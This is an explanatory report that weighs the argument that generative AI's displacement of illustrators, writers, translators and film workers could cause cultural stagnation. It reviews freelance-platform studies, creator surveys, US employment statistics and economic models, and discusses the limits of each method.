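# Generative AI, the Livelihoods of Creative and Knowledge Workers, and the Risk of Cultural Stagnation

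## What does the stagnation argument claim?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, music, video or code on request, after training on large collections of human work. It has brought the cost of a passable illustration, press release or short program close to zero, and some of the people who used to sell such work have lost commissions, pay or a first job. Economists call these losses displacement. According to the stagnation argument, if machines replace enough human creators, fewer people will make new work or learn a craft, and culture and the skilled fields will stop developing. Judges, trade unions, economists and researchers of cultural evolution have all made versions of this argument, but the versions differ, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

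### How the software learns and how creators earn

Engineers build a language model by cutting text into small units, mostly words and punctuation marks, and adjusting the model until it predicts the next unit well. Image generators learn patterns from pictures in a comparable way. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California illustrated the consequence in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a copyright case that thirteen authors brought against the owner of Facebook. If the only bridge in a model's training data were the Golden Gate, he wrote, a user who asked for a bridge would probably get an orange-red suspension bridge. The same intuition underlies the recombination assumption, which holds that AI can only rework what people have already made. The example doesn't settle whether that assumption is true, because developers also train models by trial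 and error, but it does show why AI firms need so much human work. They have gathered most of it from the web without the makers' consent and without paying them, as Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Market Design for AI*.

Those makers earn their living in several ways, often at once. An illustrator sells commissions, a game artist or programmer draws a salary, a novelist or songwriter collects royalties (a share of each sale or stream), and a newsletter writer may depend on subscriptions. Many also take routine paid work, such as copywriting or teaching, to fund time for the work they care about. Australian artists' gross income averaged A$54,500 in 2021/22, of which A$23,200 came from creative work, A$15,300 from arts-related work such as teaching, and A$16,000 from jobs outside the arts, according to Macquarie University's *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*. Only 9%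 of Australian artists could spend all their working time on their creative practice, according to an article in The Conversation.

AI can therefore harm novels even if it doesn't reduce novelists' book sales. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of novelists said generative AI had already cut their income, for example through the loss of other work that supports their writing. This figure reflects what novelists believe caused the loss, which is weaker evidence than a record of their earnings.

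### Five steps from lost work to stagnation

Laid out in full, the argument is a chain, and different evidence bears on each part of it.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI lowers creators' pay or hiring. | Have freelance artists, writers and designers lost work? What do national statistics show for creative jobs? What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay? |
| 2. Lower reward makes fewer people create or train. | Do people create less when AI competes with them? Will people still learn skills and share what they know? |
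| 3. Less new human work appears. | Do people create less when AI competes with them? |
| 4. AI cannot make up the loss. | Are AI-made books and music adding anything of value? Does AI make creative work more alike? Can AI produce new culture by itself? |
| 5. Culture and skilled fields therefore stop developing. | Will people still learn skills and share what they know? Would a decline in human creation correct itself? |

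Any of these can fail while the rest hold. Pay need not fall if cheaper production brings in new customers, or if an illustrator with an AI tool finishes twice as many jobs at a lower price each. Lower pay need not reduce the number of writers and artists either, since many people write and paint for reasons other than money. But The Conversation reported that two-thirds of the Australian artists wanted more time for creative work and could not afford it, so income helps people spend more time on that work even if they would happily do it for nothing.

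Fewer professionals may still produce as much as before with AI's help, or amateurs may fill the gap. If human output does shrink, machines might replace it with new work that people value, a possibility the argument rejects mainly by relying on the recombination assumption. Even a real loss might be temporary, because scarce human work could command a higher price and draw people back. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance.

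### What would count as stagnation

"Stagnation" can refer to at least four different declines. The number of new works could fall. Variety could fall, with as many works as before but more of them alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Novelty could fall even if variety doesn't, since a thousand songs in a thousand existing styles would be varied but not novel. Outstanding works could also become rarer, even as the average improves.

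Cultural stagnation is best understood as a lasting fall in the rate at which new and valued works, styles and ideas appear, whoever or whatever makes them. AI makes it easy to produce more works, so the total number could rise while nothing memorable appears.

Developmental stagnation occurs when people stop acquiring a craft's higher skills, so that the craft or field stops advancing. At least for a time, it can occur without stagnation in the work that audiences receive, and vice versa. Audiences might enjoy a stream of new machine-made music even if hardly anyone learns to compose. Conversely, people might keep training as composers for pleasure, much as they still run despite having cars, while the music that reaches most listeners stays the same.

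Complaints of cultural stagnation also predate generative AI. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Our overfitted century* points to a decade of film sequels and remakes, and cites the writer Adam Mastroianni, who found that people in the past more often complained about too much novelty. If culture was already slowing down, the period before generative AI is a poor baseline for judging AI's effect.

### Who makes the argument, and in what form

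Judge Chhabria put the argument in legal terms. He reasoned that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, and that a model that can generate endless biographies weakens the market for them and so the incentive to write them. Lawyers call this harm dilution, meaning that each work sells less or gets less attention because the number of works grows faster than demand. Crowding out occurs when human creators respond by producing less. Chhabria expected that Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably survive, but that lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would suffer, as would the typical romance or spy novel. These were predictions, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented no evidence of dilution. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, nonetheless welcomed the reasoning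 as a "critical judicial recognition" of the harm to creative professions.

Trade unions focus more on how newcomers are trained. In IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, British, Irish, Spanish and Italian labour groups argue that studios use AI mostly for tasks that junior staff would once have done. They say this deprives newcomers of a way into the industry, which then misses out on their fresh perspectives. Cultural critics are more concerned with the effect on audiences. Pope Leo XIV, in a message from the Vatican (2026), warned that people could become passive consumers while masterpieces serve as "mere training grounds for machines". The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal has written in Fortune (2026) about AI narrowing culture.

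In an economic model by Dai and colleagues, a dominant AI firm sets a price for human work, and creators then decide how much effort to put in. If the firm can take the work for free, creators have little reason to invest in it. Strong copyright only partly solves this, because a dominant buyer still pays less than the best work requires. The firm also prefers material that represents common taste, so the most original creators lose most, which the economists call the "originality penalty". Over time, creators come to rely on a good AI model, their work grows more alike, and the next AI model is trained on that work. The outcome resembles model collapse, in which a model repeatedly trained on AI-made material loses quality and variety, but here it happens even with a steady supply of new human work.

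Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, assumes that buyers cannot tell what they are buying. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a specialist's article is worth $100 to a buyer and a cheap imitation $60, and that inspection is halfway between useless and perfect. Checking is worth about $20, half of the $40 difference, so a buyer won't check if it costs $25. If half the articles on the market are imitations, the buyer pays the average, $80. A specialist who needs $85 to cover years of training gives up, the share of specialist work shrinks, and the price falls towards $60.

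Cao thinks checking survives in clinical medicine, where mistakes have serious consequences, and has largely disappeared on content platforms that reward clicks and watch time. The model is based on the assumption that the specialist's work is better than the imitation. If the imitation serves the buyer just as well, the specialist still leaves and human skill is lost, but the buyer has no reason to mind.

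Researchers of cultural evolution study how practices and ideas change as people copy one another. *Machine culture*, a 2023 framework paper by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, divides this process into variation (the stock of different works and practices), transmission (how people pass them on) and selection (which ones spread). Machines now affect all three. Image generators add variation by combining concepts, as when OpenAI's DALL·E drew an avocado-shaped armchair. Chatbots transmit knowledge somewhat as a teacher does, though they poorly represent languages and communities that have left little text. Recommendation systems select what people see.

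The framework leaves open whether machine creativity will increase or reduce human participation, listing its possible effect as "facilitation or crowding out." There are precedents for both: digital cameras let more people take good photographs, while farming reduced the need to hunt. Participation matters because, as Brinkmann and colleagues observe, the number of people contributing to a culture has historically limited how fast it could evolve.

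Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated part of this argument in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. Each learner copies the most skilled person within reach. Most fall short, but their results scatter, and progress comes from the rare learner who surpasses the person they copied. If N learners all copy the same best performer, the top skill rises each generation by roughly β(ln N + 0.58) − α, where α is the typical shortfall and β the scatter. In the simulation, letting AI do the work halved both quantities, while using it for advice cut the shortfall by a fifth and the scatter by only a twentieth. The population that let AI do the work had higher typical skill early on, but the advice-takers overtook it after 18 generations. But when individuals in a single mixed population imitated whoever was doing well, letting AI do the work prevailed. These results depend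 on how much scatter AI removes, which the researchers assumed, so the simulation cannot show that real creators are losing variety.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the most sweeping version of the argument, which is that AI displaces people from culture in three ways. In production, AI works outcompete human works on cost and personalisation, so human makers lose income and audience. In selection, algorithms take over deciding which ideas and styles spread. In participation, AI companions, tutors and debating partners replace the people with whom we form and test our values. "Memetic capture" is Sahoo's term for the process by which culture, as a result, stops serving mainly human ends without people being able to recognise the change.

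That last condition makes the thesis hard to test, since a contented public would be consistent with it. Sahoo proposes an index that includes the share of widely consumed works that are made mainly by people, which would at least measure the production part of the thesis. The paper is a policy argument and offers no such measurements.

### The case that cheaper tools widen participation

Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’*, reply that people have forecast this kind of ruin many times. The fifteenth-century friar Filippo de Strata complained that cheap print was banishing superior authors. Publishers feared paperbacks, and the American musicians' union feared synthesizers and drum machines. In each case, on their account, costs fell, more people could take part and the market grew. They add an estimate by Will Page, formerly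 Spotify's chief economist, that more music now comes out in a day than in the whole of 1989, while many older catalogues have gained value. (Slater spent fifteen years on Google's public policy team.)

The history is a good reason not to assume harm, but it is a weaker guide to who gains, because the value of a catalogue of famous songs is little evidence of an unknown songwriter's prospects. The comparison with AI is also limited because every paperback still needed an author. Two judges have disagreed over much the same point. William Alsup, ruling in a case against Anthropic, compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria answered that teaching schoolchildren to write does not let one person generate countless competing books.

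Defenders of AI also dispute the idea that recombination is second-rate. The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026) cites the film-maker Kirby Ferguson's argument that copying, transforming and combining drive all creativity, including hip hop sampling. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) accepts that new recombinations by AI may lead to substantial innovation. If they are right, a machine that only recombines existing work could still add something.

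### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the evidence on pay and hiring comes from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected one. Suppose freelance illustrators earned $1,000 a month before image generators appeared and $850 afterwards, while event photographers went from $900 to $860. Illustrators lost $150 and photographers lost $40, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, a loss of $110 a month.

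That estimate depends on the assumption that both groups' incomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If displaced illustrators took up photography and their competition caused $20 of the photographers' loss, the true effect on illustrators would be $130. Averages can also mislead, because the mean income of those who remain rises when the lowest earners quit.

Researchers also have to decide who counts as affected, and many use AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. It does not measure actual use. A Brookings review of the research notes that several clerical occupations have high exposure but low current use, and that different exposure measures give different results. Employers may also have over-hired in exposed occupations during the pandemic, or rising interest rates may have hurt those occupations more than others. One study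 in the review found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

The choice of data source matters as much as the choice of exposure score. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of young workers fell more in exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and found that unemployment rose less among exposed workers. Brookings makes clear that both can be right, because they measured different things and the household survey is too small to show much about narrow age groups. Surveys of creators cover work that payroll data miss, but people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. A freelance platform logs each job with its date and price, but its data can't distinguish a designer who has moved to private clients from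 one who has given up.

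## Have freelance artists, writers and designers lost work?

Freelance writers, translators and many illustrators have lost work to generative AI. Graphic designers have fared better, and video and animation make up a growing share of advertised jobs. It is harder to establish how much work people have lost, because records from freelance platforms don't show why clients stopped posting jobs. Creators can suggest reasons in surveys, but they can't report commissions they were never offered.

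### The first months after ChatGPT

Economists looked first at Upwork, a website where clients post short remote jobs and freelancers bid for them. A client who prefers a chatbot can stop hiring, so any effect should appear quickly. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It used difference-in-differences to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Relative to the others, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%.

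For designers, image editors and artists, the researchers used the April 2022 release of the image generator DALL·E 2 as the turning point (its rival Midjourney followed in July). They found almost the same losses, 2.1% of jobs and 5.2% of earnings. Coincidence is less likely because two groups lost similar amounts after separate releases.

The average freelancer in the sample earned about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss is only roughly $10 a month. The loss wasn't spread evenly across months. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month dropped by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level.

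Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong reputation protected freelancers, whether they measured it by past earnings, number of past jobs, client ratings or hourly rate. If anything, the better freelancers lost more, though many of those estimates were too imprecise to be reliable, and the researchers call the evidence "suggestive". They later dropped that caution in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, writing that high-skill freelancers were "disproportionately affected", but the paper's wording is safer to rely on. If better freelancers did lose more, one possible reason is that AI tools brought beginners closer to expert quality while experts kept charging higher prices.

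Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts instead of earnings. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that relies on manual skills. Writing posts fell most, by about 30%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports a 17% fall for image work such as graphic design and 3D modelling.

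Some writers leaving may partly explain why writing posts fell by 30% while writers' jobs fell by only 2%. Suppose 50 writers share 100 jobs a month, two each. If clients post only 70 jobs and 15 writers give up, the remaining 35 still have two each, and a study of those 35 would find no loss. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had closed an account. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which the number of active freelancers in writing and translation shrank, though demand shrank faster.

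Earlier research had linked Google's machine translation to lower employment among translators, and ChatGPT reduced their work further. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched freelance translators with comparable freelancers in construction design and found that the translators took on 9% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and also found that demand fell for writing and translation, while it rose for some skills that ChatGPT complemented or did not directly affect.

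### Whether the falls lasted

The studies by Hui, Demirci and their colleagues use data that end by mid-2023, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. The best evidence on the period since then comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork. Its "content writing" category includes blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions, so it is the closest thing to a record of freelance copywriting. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork job posts overall.

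The decline continued into 2026. Content writing fell from about 1.8% of all posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later, losing nearly a third of its share. Professional and business writing lost about a fifth of its share, and art and illustration about a tenth. Graphic, editorial and presentation design barely changed, from 10.6% to 10.5%, while video and animation rose from 8.6% to 10%. Translation is not among the fifteen categories that lost the most share, although a small category could shrink a lot without making that list.

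The 2026 figures do not by themselves show how many jobs were lost, because a category can lose share without losing posts if the rest of the site grows. They also do not prove that AI was the cause. Chin and colleagues checked whether the categories in which people use ChatGPT heavily were the ones losing share. In 43 of 63 categories, heavy use coincided with a falling share or light use with a rising one. The other 20 did not fit this pattern. Both companies would presumably like to show that AI and freelancing can thrive together, so their finding on writing is more credible because it suggests the opposite.

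*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks firms' spending on freelancers through card and invoice records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. More than half of the firms that bought work through online freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the same quarter of 2025. The firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their freelance spending most, and for each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic.

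This finding probably overstates AI's effect. A firm that paid for a logo in 2022 may not need another, and Stevens does not report how many clients normally leave over three years. Firms selected for unusually heavy spending in one quarter will tend to spend less later, even without AI. The records also cover every kind of freelance work, from illustration to consulting.

### What creators report

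The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, asked illustrators in 2026 whether they had lost a job because a client chose generative AI. Of the 549 who replied, 46% said yes, up from 32% in 2025. Among those who described themselves as belonging to a marginalised group, 60% said they had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. Over half of all respondents said their illustration income had fallen in the past twelve months, though not necessarily because of AI. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Beijing News (新京报) summary of a report in the British trade magazine The Bookseller, gives the fullest account of the results.

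Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the year's loss at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. The average loss in the association's 2025 survey was £9,262, a figure that SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) and others repeat. A few very large losses probably pull that average well above what most affected illustrators lose.

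Surveys have asked other groups of creators similar questions. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers a large survey by the Freelance League of Japan, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* covers a smaller Japanese survey by the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports results for British photographers, and The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* covers an older British survey by the Society of Authors.

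| Who answered | Replies | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| UK illustrators, 2026 | 549 | 46% had lost a job to AI |
| UK photographers, 2026 | About 600 | 58% had lost work to AI |
| UK writers, translators and illustrators, 2024 | 787 | A third of translators and a quarter of illustrators had lost work to AI |
| Japanese manga artists, illustrators and other creators | 24,991 | About 12% had lost income to AI in the past year |
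| Japanese visual creators, 2026 | About 300 | 22% had lost income to AI in the past year; 9% had gained |

British illustrators were two to four times as likely as Japanese ones to report harm from AI, but much of that gap arises because the British question was about lost work and the Japanese ones were about lower income. An illustrator who lost a £200 job to AI and then found another would report a loss in the British survey but no drop in income in the Japanese ones. The two measures can differ widely. Among British photographers, 58% had lost work to AI, while respondents' income rose by 10% on the year.

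The Freelance League's figure also seems to leave out small losses, since it combines the 9.3% who lost between a tenth and a half of their income with the 2.7% who lost more than half. A rough conversion brings the two countries' figures closer together. If the British illustrators who could estimate their losses are typical of all who lost work, about 18% of British respondents lost £5,000 or more in the year, which is not far from Nikkei's 22%.

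The two Japanese surveys differ less on severe losses than they seem to. In the Nikkei survey, a fifth of those whose income fell said their sales had dropped by half or more. That is about 4% of all respondents, compared with 2.7% in the League's survey. Some of the difference between Britain and Japan may still be real. Japanese clients may have been slower to switch to AI, or more of the Japanese respondents may earn their living from their own stories and characters rather than from commissions. The published results aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

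In the University of Cambridge survey, 39% of British novelists reported a loss of income, and 85% expected AI to reduce their future income. The second figure is a forecast by worried people, so it provides little evidence of what they have lost so far.

### Why the surveys may mislead in both directions

The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, said that the answers would feed into campaigning and talks with government, which gave people with a grievance an extra reason to reply. It asked readers to pass it on, but it also asked for replies from people whom AI had not affected. Response rates in this field are low. About 20% of the Association of Photographers' members answered its survey. The Society of Authors received 787 replies, at most about 6% of those it asked, since it invited its 12,500 members and other authors as well.

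For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 illustrators have lost work to AI. If half of those 200 answer a survey but only a quarter of the other 800 do, 100 of the 300 responses will report a loss. The survey result would be 33%, although the true share is 20%.

The rise from 32% to 46% among British illustrators is more reliable than either figure alone, provided that similar people answered in both years. With 549 replies, the 2026 figure has a margin of error of about four points, much less than the 14-point rise. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) reports that the share of photographers who had lost work stayed at 58% from 2025 to 2026, but the average loss they reported more than doubled.

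It is also hard to tell whether AI caused a loss of work, because illustrators rarely learn why a regular client stops calling. According to the illustrators' report, AI should not be blamed for all of the profession's troubles, since a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets have hurt it too. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one illustrator points to cut budgets, agencies that have lost contracts, and magazines that have closed or moved to quick social media content.

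Surveys also miss some losses. A café owner who generates a menu illustration never contacts an illustrator, so no illustrator counts the job as lost. Surveys would mostly miss the firms in Stevens's data that stopped buying freelance work for the same reason. People who have left the profession are also unlikely to answer a survey of it, and 6% of the creators in the Nikkei survey had decided to stop or were considering it.

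These errors bias the British figure in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. The figure is therefore best read as describing the several hundred illustrators who chose to reply, not all British illustrators. It is still credible that illustrators have lost work, because illustration has also declined on Upwork, where the data don't depend on survey replies.

### Lower fees, shorter deadlines and AI drafts to fix

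AI also changes the jobs that remain. In the British survey, 31% of illustrators had faced pressure to accept lower fees and 27% had been given less time. Clients had sent 62% of illustrators AI-generated images as part of a brief or mood board, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw such an image. Comic artists received these requests too (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). Creators in the Freelance League's survey also described lower fees and tighter deadlines, often with a requirement to use AI tools.

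Redrawing is a loss for the artist if a publisher would otherwise have commissioned a full illustration, because it replaces a creative job with a repair job that probably pays less. But if the client is a small business that could never have afforded an original picture, the repair is new income. The surveys don't distinguish between these cases.

Staff jobs can change in this way too. SmarterArticles describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian whom a publisher hired to draw, but whose work became writing instructions for an image generator and tidying up the results. "I ended up becoming a prompt editor," she said. She resigned. Her Instagram post about the job drew around seven million views and brought her commissions from Seattle and Los Angeles, but other illustrators can hardly count on that much attention.

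Freelancers often use generative AI while believing that it is taking their work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI, sixteen said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and thirteen were in both groups. One designer said that AI takes at most fifteen minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

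Working that much faster helps freelancers only if prices hold or they get many more orders. A designer who finishes logos ten times faster but is paid a tenth as much for each one needs ten times as many customers to earn the same amount. Rivals with the same software are looking for those customers too. In the Nikkei survey, 24% of respondents who explained a fall in their income blamed competitors' use of AI, and 40% blamed clients who had replaced their work with AI.

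Asia Business Daily reports that 24% of creators in the Nikkei survey had met clients who wanted proof that the work was made without AI. This protects demand for human work, but it also gives artists an extra task.

### Freelancers who gained

Upwork told Axios that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*). An illustrator shouldn't expect a raise of that size for learning to use an image generator. Chin and colleagues found that clients advertised hourly rates only 9% higher for AI-related jobs, and only about 1.5% higher when jobs in the same category and month were compared. Most of the advertised premium therefore reflects the kinds of work in which clients ask for AI skills.

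AI-related projects were bigger. In the same comparison, their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. A typical project combines AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. The freelancers who gain are therefore often people who can deliver a complete product, using AI for part of it.

They also tend to have experience already. Kelly Monahan, who runs Upwork's research institute, told Axios that most of the growth in AI earnings went to people who already knew their field, including graphic designers who use image or video generators. Teutloff and colleagues similarly found that in fields that AI complements, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. This is consistent with the finding that top-rated writers were also hurt, because experience helps much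 more when AI adds to what a freelancer sells than when AI can do the same job.

AI has also helped some freelancers take on new kinds of work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that the parts of the freelance market best suited to ChatGPT shrank, but that the tool made it easier for freelancers to move into programming tasks. This early evidence dates from a time when AI wrote much less of the world's code.

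Other creators market their work as human-made. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* describes illustrators and agencies that thrived in 2025 by offering visible brushstrokes and a distinctive style. These are anecdotes from people in the trade, and not every creator can succeed by being distinctive.

Illustrators as a whole have not shared in such successes. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, which found that income growth was declining.

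## What do national statistics show for creative jobs?

Average earnings for US artists held steady after generative AI arrived, at least up to 2024, but the industries that employ many of them have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. Both findings can be true because one measures average earnings and the other counts jobs. AI probably contributed to the job losses, but in film, by far the worst-hit industry, much of the evidence points to other causes.

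### Artists' earnings and hours

The most direct test of AI's effect compares how artists with high and low AI exposure fared after ChatGPT's release. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), later published in the Journal of Cultural Economics, makes this comparison for US artistic occupations, using data from 2017 to 2024. Makridis's summary for the polling firm Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, puts exposure, as a share of tasks, at about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

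Makridis took wages and job numbers from a federal survey of employers, and earnings and hours from the American Community Survey, a large household survey that also covers the self-employed. In the employer data, earnings grew slightly faster in occupations more exposed to AI than in the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In the household data, artists in exposed occupations gained modestly in 2023 and lost some of that gain in 2024.

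The employment results are less reassuring, because in some versions of the analysis jobs grew more slowly in exposed occupations in 2023. Makridis acknowledges in *Post-ChatGPT*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, that the earnings estimates are also imprecise. They are good evidence against a collapse in artists' pay, but they could easily have missed a small fall.

Hours rose more clearly than earnings, and people who work longer can earn the same each year while being paid less per hour. If an animator's annual income rose by 2% and her hours by 5%, her hourly pay would have fallen by about 3%. But hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something else must have started the increase.

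About one in four artists told Gallup that they used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists were also more likely than other workers to use it for generating ideas and automating small tasks. Makridis takes this as a sign that AI is changing how artists work rather than replacing them. That may be true of the artists who still have jobs, but illustrators who don't use AI can still lose commissions if clients use it instead of hiring them.

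Another weakness of the exposure score is that it covers language models but not image generators. If image generators hurt artists whose work involves little text, some of the damage would fall on the supposedly unaffected group, and the comparison would understate the harm.

### Jobs in film, publishing and broadcasting

Counts of jobs by industry look much worse. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, finds that US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. The only other times media jobs fell this sharply for this long were around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but there is no general recession now.

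*ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) reports similar figures from the official payroll series, with 126,300 jobs lost in film and sound recording and 82,700 in publishing between November 2022 and August 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but employment in the wider information sector also peaked that month. Measuring from a peak makes a fall look as large as possible, and some of the lost jobs may have existed only because of an unusual boom.

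Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, compared employment in film, publishing and broadcasting with the rest of the economy. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, employment fell by 6.0% in the three industries and rose by 3.9% elsewhere. The two groups had followed parallel trends before then, so the gap of about ten percentage points is new. The researchers do not claim that AI caused it, since other shocks to media companies from late 2022 could have produced the same gap.

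They also looked for a link between jobs in these industries and local demand for AI skills. In metropolitan areas where employers advertised more jobs requiring such skills, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds tended to be lower, and this link grew stronger after late 2022. Employment of graduates tended to be higher in those areas, though that link weakened. These patterns are suggestive, but the advertisements cover the whole information sector, including telecoms and data companies, so a rise in them doesn't show that local film studios or publishers were adopting AI.

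The decline may have slowed recently. The information sector lost 21,000 jobs in August 2026, 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employment in film and music rose in November, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), but this was only one month of growth after four years of decline.

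### How pay can hold up while jobs disappear

The dates explain only part of the difference. Makridis's data end in 2024, when AI tools were much weaker, and Politano's run into the summer of 2026. But Palmedo and colleagues' data also end in 2024 and already show a fall.

Makridis studied occupations, while Politano studied industries. A studio's accountants and drivers count as film industry employees but not as artists, and an illustrator at a toy company is an artist who works in neither film nor publishing. If a studio closes, its animators and actors all lose their jobs, and Politano's count includes all of these losses. Makridis's comparison might show no difference, because both the more exposed and the less exposed occupations lost jobs.

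That is an advantage if the studio closed for a reason unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates, but a drawback if it closed because viewers had switched to AI-made videos. Makridis's method can detect AI taking over an animator's tasks, but it can miss dilution that harms everyone who works on a film.

Average pay can also stay steady or rise because low earners have left. For example, if a studio employs three junior artists earning $50,000 each and seven senior artists earning $90,000 each, dismissing the juniors raises average pay from $78,000 to $90,000.

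Industry payroll counts leave out the self-employed, so a staff editor who is dismissed and goes freelance disappears from them but remains in the household survey. Official figures differ on whether creative occupations are growing. Art and design was among the occupational groups that shrank from 2022 to 2024, according to the consultancy Baron (2026). Yet *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, uses household data and finds that since ChatGPT's release employment has risen among writers and artists and fallen among actors and dancers. A move from staff jobs to freelancing could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the household survey samples only about 60,000 households and will include very few dancers.

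Second jobs also complicate the count, because US payroll statistics count a person once for every job they hold. An artist who loses half her hours and takes a part-time job elsewhere therefore adds to the total. European data suggest that this is a concern in the arts. In *Les Misérables*, Laliotis and Makridis (2026) found that where spending on culture was higher, arts graduates were more likely to hold several jobs, but artists' disadvantages in pay and job quality did not narrow. The study concerns cultural budgets rather than AI, but it shows that more jobs in the arts need not mean better livelihoods. European evidence on AI and artists' jobs is still thin.

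### Other explanations for the losses

Every digital part of the arts is losing jobs, while in-person entertainment is growing. Politano considers this contrast perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. The pattern fits AI, which can imitate a film scene more easily than a night at a concert, but it fits other causes just as well. Politano himself describes how file-sharing and then cheap streaming pushed musicians towards touring long before generative AI existed. A better test is to look for patterns that AI would produce but other causes would not.

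The drop in film and television production and the fall in acting jobs fit the end of the streaming boom better than direct replacement of workers by AI. According to Otis College, streaming companies spent more on new shows than subscriptions brought in, then cut their budgets, and far less has been made since. Fewer productions should mean losses for everyone involved, including actors and set builders. If AI were replacing film workers directly, studios would make as many films and shows with fewer people, and the losses would be heaviest in jobs such as visual effects and editing.

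The college also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, with similar results. None said that AI had replaced an entire role. The owner of a visual effects company described a television production on which paying 15 artists to fix AI output wiped out the savings from using it. The interviews took place in late 2025 and early 2026, but the tools have improved since.

AI could also have made the slump worse without replacing anyone on set. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewing time to user-made videos, which are increasingly made with AI. Studios that lose viewers this way commission fewer shows, and the resulting job losses look the same in the figures as those from the end of a boom.

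The 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors should have caused a sudden fall in employment and then a rebound. The official payroll survey leaves out many strikers because it counts only people who were paid during the monthly reference period, while the household survey still counts them as employed. The strikes can explain a dip in 2023, but not why film employment was still reaching new lows in the summer of 2026, unless they led studios to cancel projects permanently.

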